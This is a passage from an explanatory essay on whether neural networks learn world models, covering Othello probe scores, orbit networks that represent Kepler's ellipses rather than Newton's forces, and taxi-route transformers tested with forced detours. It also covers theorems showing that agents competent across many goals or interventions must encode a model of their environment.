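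The networks partly grouped boards by their legal moves instead. The transformer scored 0.46 at distinguishing boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 at distinguishing boards with different ones, and the other networks showed the same pattern. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to reconstruct the whole board, the reconstructions often had discs in the wrong places but the right set of legal moves. This makes sense, since distinguishing boards with the same legal moves does little to help a network trained to predict the next move.

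It is less clear how well these scores predict success on useful tasks. The researchers also trained the networks to judge from the moves which player had more discs. The transformer trained on Othello was right 95.6% of the time, against 75.4% for the untrained one, although its probe scores were no better. Vafa and colleagues report that networks with better probe scores did better on three tasks of this kind, with correlations between 0.48 and 0.96 for accuracy, but they give these correlations without signs. When calculated from their published scores for the ten networks, the correlations have almost exactly those sizes but are all negative, so networks with a higher combined score did worse. The correlations stay negative when the network with the most extreme score is left out.

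The scores also depend on the number of fine-tuning examples. With 10 examples instead of 100, the transformer scored 0.86 for respecting state and 0.36 for distinguishing it. With 500, it scored 0.58 and 0.85. The probe is a sensible way to test what a network carries over to new tasks, but we should not decide whether the network has a world model from a single pair of scores.

### Ellipses or forces

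In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the orbit network had not learned about forces. They first examined how it received the positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and represented each interval by a separate symbol. At the start of training, the symbols for neighbouring intervals are as unrelated as any others, so the network had to learn from the data which ones were close together, and it did so only roughly. The best weighted sum of a symbol's internal quantities gave its location with an R² of 0.86, and points on a circle came out as four blurred clusters. With such an inaccurate map of positions, the network could hardly calculate distances, let alone forces.

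How the input is described matters in other tasks too. Mesbah and Wu (2026), in *Before We Adapt*, trained small world models in one room and tested them in other rooms where the same rules applied. Models given the agent's global coordinates made larger errors in the new rooms, while those given its distances from nearby obstacles were much more stable.

Liu and colleagues gave their network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. This caused a different problem, because each small error fed into the next prediction, and after a few steps the predicted planet could fall into the sun or fly off to infinity. Adding noise to the past positions during training made the network more robust to its own errors. With the right amount of noise, it predicted more accurately than networks that used symbols, at every training set size the researchers tried.

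Even this network did not represent the forces precisely as long as it received 100 past positions. That changed when the researchers gave it only two. The reason for trying two is that Newton's mechanics needs no more. If $\mathbf r_t$ is the planet's position at step $t$, $\Delta t$ is the time between steps and $\mathbf a_t$ is the acceleration that the sun's gravity causes, then approximately

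$$\mathbf r_{t+1} = 2\mathbf r_t - \mathbf r_{t-1} + \mathbf a_t\,\Delta t^2.$$

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the sun. In the experiment's units, $\mathbf a_t = -\mathbf r_t/|\mathbf r_t|^3$ and $\Delta t = 0.2$. Suppose a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 moves from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0) in one time step. Without gravity, it would next move to (1.020, 0.199). Gravity subtracts 0.04 from the first coordinate, which gives (0.980, 0.199), the correct position to three decimal places.

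A network with 100 positions can instead use the shape of the orbit. Every ellipse with the sun at one focus satisfies

$$|\mathbf r| = p - e_x x - e_y y,$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the planet's coordinates and $p$, $e_x$ and $e_y$ are three constants that fix the size, elongation and direction of the ellipse. Three positions are enough to solve for the constants, and additional positions average out the noise. The network can then continue the curve without calculating any force.

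To find out which quantities the networks represented, Liu and colleagues trained linear probes to read them from the internal activity.

| Past positions the network receives | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse | Error on future positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 | Higher |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 | Lower |

The network that precisely represented Kepler's ellipses predicted unseen orbits better than the one that precisely represented Newton's forces. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the ellipse being less sensitive to noise. A developer who chose between the two by their errors on new orbits would have discarded the network that represented Newton's forces.

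The experiment is weaker evidence about how the networks calculate, because the researchers read quantities from the networks but did not alter those quantities to see whether the predictions changed. Their success in reading the force in the case with two positions is also not very surprising. Rearranging the formula above gives $\mathbf a_t = (\mathbf r_{t+1} - 2\mathbf r_t + \mathbf r_{t-1})/\Delta t^2$, so anyone with the two positions and an accurate prediction of the next one can get the force from a weighted sum of the three.

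Their data were also simpler, with the same interval between observations and the same mass for the sun throughout, whereas Vafa and colleagues had varied the star's mass from half to five times that of our sun. Two positions aren't enough to determine the star's mass, so a network given only two could not have predicted the orbits in Vafa and colleagues' data accurately.

### Is an ellipse any less real?

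Liu and colleagues describe the ellipse network as a curve-fitter that effectively memorises the training distribution, rather than a model that has discovered the governing mechanism. This description understates the value of the ellipse. For a single planet and a fixed star, the ellipse follows from Newton's law, and it holds for orbits that were not in the training data. A metal marker on an X-ray, by contrast, predicts a disease only because of how one hospital works. The ellipse is as real as the force in the sense that it predicts further cases from the same source, and it was more useful in this experiment.

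Fitting a curve to past positions and calculating from the force can give different predictions when conditions change. Suppose a forward push raises the speed of the planet on the circular orbit of radius 1 by 10%. The planet then moves onto an ellipse that reaches a distance of about 1.53. A method that fits one ellipse to the last 100 positions would mix points from the old and new orbits. A method that uses the force and the last two positions would be right again as soon as both positions came from the new orbit. Liu and colleagues expect a network with the correct mechanism to cope better with unfamiliar situations like this, but they call this speculation and did not test it.

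Doubling the star's mass would also make the force network's predictions wrong. It was trained with one mass, so at best it learned how strongly that star attracts a planet at each distance, which is only part of Newton's law. The planet's path would still be an ellipse with the star at one focus, so the ellipse network might get the shape right.

Newton's law has limits too, since it doesn't fully explain the orbit of Mercury. It seems better to say under which changes a relationship still holds than to divide relationships into real laws and mere curves. An ellipse still describes the orbit when the planet changes, Newton's force law also holds when the planet is pushed or other bodies are added, and general relativity covers cases where Newton's law fails. On this view, Vafa and colleagues' network learned something real about orbits, but not the part that would have helped it predict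 forces.

### Taxi routes and detours

A similar weakness had appeared in an earlier experiment when the conditions changed. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan. The transformers received the start, the destination and the turns so far, such as "north" or "south-west", and learned to predict the next turn. They never received the map, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

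The researchers used three kinds of training data: shortest routes, routes that were shortest after street lengths were randomly changed, and random walks. For new pairs of start and destination, between 96% and 99% of the generated routes were valid. The network trained on shortest routes produced routes that were the shortest possible 97% of the time.

The researchers then forced detours. At a certain share of the turns, they replaced the network's choice with the legal turn it rated lowest, while keeping the destination reachable. The table gives the percentage of routes that were still valid.

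| Training data | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% of turns | 50% of turns | 75% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99 | 66 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortest routes with altered lengths | 96 | 64 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | 99 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 51 |

The network trained on shortest routes had nearly perfect results on the ordinary test, but it had trouble with detours at one turn in a hundred, which a driver with a map would handle easily. The ordinary test didn't reveal this weakness because shortest routes never include a wrong turn.

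Checking one turn at a time can't reliably reveal such faults. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until every column is full. A program that always picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, although it keeps no record of the board. Two positions may allow the same next moves and differ only in which moves are legal much later.

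The researchers therefore compared longer continuations. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, a network with a coherent map should accept the same continuations after both. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the networks scored 0.10, 0.05 and 0.50, in the order of the table. For pairs of routes that lead to different places, the network trained on shortest routes identified only 20% of the continuations that were legal from one place but not the other, while the network trained on random walks identified nearly all of them.

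They also drew a map from the random-walk network's routes. It had streets running in impossible directions and crossing over one another. When the researchers added errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to Manhattan, so occasional random errors did not fully explain the impossible streets.

In the same study, an Othello network trained on random games did well on these tests and handled forced moves, while one trained on championship games did badly. Championship games and shortest routes, like the expert recordings in Nam and colleagues' robot tasks, rarely show what happens after an unusual choice.

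### A good map, badly used

The tangled map does not prove that the random-walk network lacked an accurate one. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map in its internal activity. For 99.6% of the intersections, they could read the taxi's location correctly at least 90% of the time. They also altered the activity to "move" the taxi to a different intersection next to its destination. In 93% of 200 trials, the network then output the correct turn from there, compared with 8% when they inserted a random intersection instead.

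Beckmann and colleagues trace most of the illegal turns to mistakes about location. The network stores thousands of intersections in a few hundred dimensions, so their representations overlap. Late in a long ride that is still far from its destination, the signal for the current intersection weakens, and the signal for a wrong one can become stronger. Such rides were rare in training, where a ride started 9 moves from its destination, but the test that produced the tangled map used pairs that were typically 32 moves apart. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) had already shortened the test routes for a similar reason, so that failures of long-range planning would not count as faults in the map.

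The researchers tested their explanation by strengthening the signal for the correct intersection after every move. In their version of the test with 75% detours, the success rate rose from 63.1% to 71.9%, which supports the explanation, although more than a quarter of the rides still failed. The score for comparing continuations fell from 0.98 to 0.17 when they moved the destination further away, even though the network still placed both routes at the same, correct intersection. That score therefore depends heavily on how difficult the continuations are.

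The original conclusion still holds for the network trained on shortest routes. Beckmann and colleagues could read the location reliably at only 12.7% of intersections, and the network's success rate with detours was zero. It found the best route for almost every new pair of addresses but had mostly failed to learn the city's map, which makes it the clearest case here of accurate predictions without the structure behind them.

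### How good must an agent be before it needs a model?

Each of these networks did well on some new inputs and badly on others. Two theorems show that an agent, meaning anything that chooses actions to reach a goal, must have learned a model of its environment if it does well enough across a wide enough range of situations.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that is told how its environment has changed and can then choose well without further training. The agent must do this for every local intervention, which sets or transforms one variable without regard to the others, and for every random mixture of such interventions. For almost all decision problems that meet their conditions, anyone who knows the agent's goal and its choices in all these cases can work out the complete causal model of the variables that affect the goal.

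A small invented example shows how choices can reveal a cause. An agent may bet on whether $Y$ will be 1. It wins one point if so, loses one point if $Y$ is 0, and can decline the bet. A researcher announces that with probability $q$ she will set another variable, $X$, to 1 and let $Y$ take its course, and that otherwise she will set $Y$ to 0. If $p$ is the probability that $Y$ is 1 after she sets $X$ to 1, the expected gain from betting is

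$$q(2p - 1) - (1 - q) = 2pq - 1.$$

A good agent bets only if $q$ is greater than $1/(2p)$. If the researcher raises $q$ slowly and the agent starts betting at 0.625, then $p$ must be 0.8. She repeats this with $X$ set to 0, and the agent starts betting at 0.833, so the probability with $X$ set to 0 is 0.6. The researcher has therefore learned from the bets alone that setting $X$ to 1 instead of 0 raises the chance of $Y$ by 20 percentage points. (If $p$ is below one half, the agent never bets, and she has to use mixtures that set $Y$ to 1 instead.) With storks as $X$ and births as $Y$, both rounds would give the same probability, even if the records showed a strong correlation.

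The general proof also works by finding the mixtures at which the best choice changes. If the agent's choices are only nearly optimal, the recovered model is approximate and may miss weak causal links. When the shortfall from optimal is small, the model's error grows in proportion to it. The theorem assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the variables it depends on, as with a bet or a diagnosis. It also excludes tasks where the same choice is best whatever the environment is like.

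Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the environment fixed and vary the goals. The environment has finitely many states, all of them visible to the agent and each reachable from every other, and the probabilities of moving between them never change. A goal can be a sequence of up to $n$ subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent's chance of reaching any such goal must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. Its choices then determine an estimate $\hat P$ of each transition probability $P$, the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state, with

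$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a probability of 0.5 and a perfect agent, the error is at most 0.1 if $n$ is 51 and at most 0.01 if $n$ is 5,001. If the agent does only half as well as possible, the error is still at most 0.14 with $n = 51$.

The proof relies on which alternative the agent pursues when given an either-or goal. Suppose a button lights a lamp with an unknown probability, and the agent will press it ten times. It must commit in advance to either "at most $k$ lights" or "more than $k$ lights", and a good agent picks the more likely one. If it chooses "more than 6" when $k = 6$ and "at most 7" when $k = 7$, the lamp's probability must be between about 0.65 and 0.74. Longer sequences narrow the range, so the choices of agents that can handle many subgoals reveal a more accurate model.

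An agent that cares only about the next moment can choose perfectly without having learned the transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect choices for such immediate goals place no useful limits on what those probabilities could be.

Hardly any real agent satisfies a guarantee that covers every goal. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The researchers still recovered a fairly accurate model, and its average error fell as the agents became able to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result, as its title indicates, to environments that the agent can't fully see.

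### What the theorems leave open

Both theorems assume a level of competence that no ordinary test set can establish. A pneumonia detector that does well at five hospitals has not coped with every possible intervention on every relevant variable, so the causal theorem doesn't apply to it. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that can handle fewer changes to still reveal some causal knowledge, but they have not proved how much. The theorems also don't guarantee that training will produce an agent with the competence they assume. If the training data don't contain enough information to identify the causes, no method can learn to cope with all the changes.

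What it means for an agent to "contain" a model is also debatable. The proofs show that someone with unlimited access to the agent's choices could calculate one. They would also apply to an enormous table that lists the best action for every state and goal, although nothing in it looks or works like a model. Richens and colleagues accept that they have proved that a model exists in the agent's choices, not that the agent uses it to plan. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term "world model" has become ambiguous, partly because any rule for choosing actions can be regarded as an implicit model of the world. Finding out whether a particular network uses a map still requires the kind of work that Beckmann and colleagues did.

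The theorem about goals also doesn't require a model to learn a law like Newton's. Richens and colleagues count any accurate account of which state follows which action as a world model, even if it isn't compact and explains nothing. A network that predicts a planet's next position by continuing an ellipse would meet the corresponding standard for orbits. The theorem is therefore compatible with Vafa and colleagues' finding that a network can predict orbits almost perfectly without being able to work out the forces.

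The causal theorem requires an agent to know more. Suppose that a barometer reading and the air pressure always change in the same step. To reach its goals in an unchanged environment, an agent only needs to know how the two change together after each of its actions, not which one causes the other. But if somebody turns the needle by hand, an agent that has the causes reversed will wrongly expect the pressure to change. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent needs strictly more knowledge to cope with changed environments than to pursue new goals in a familiar one.
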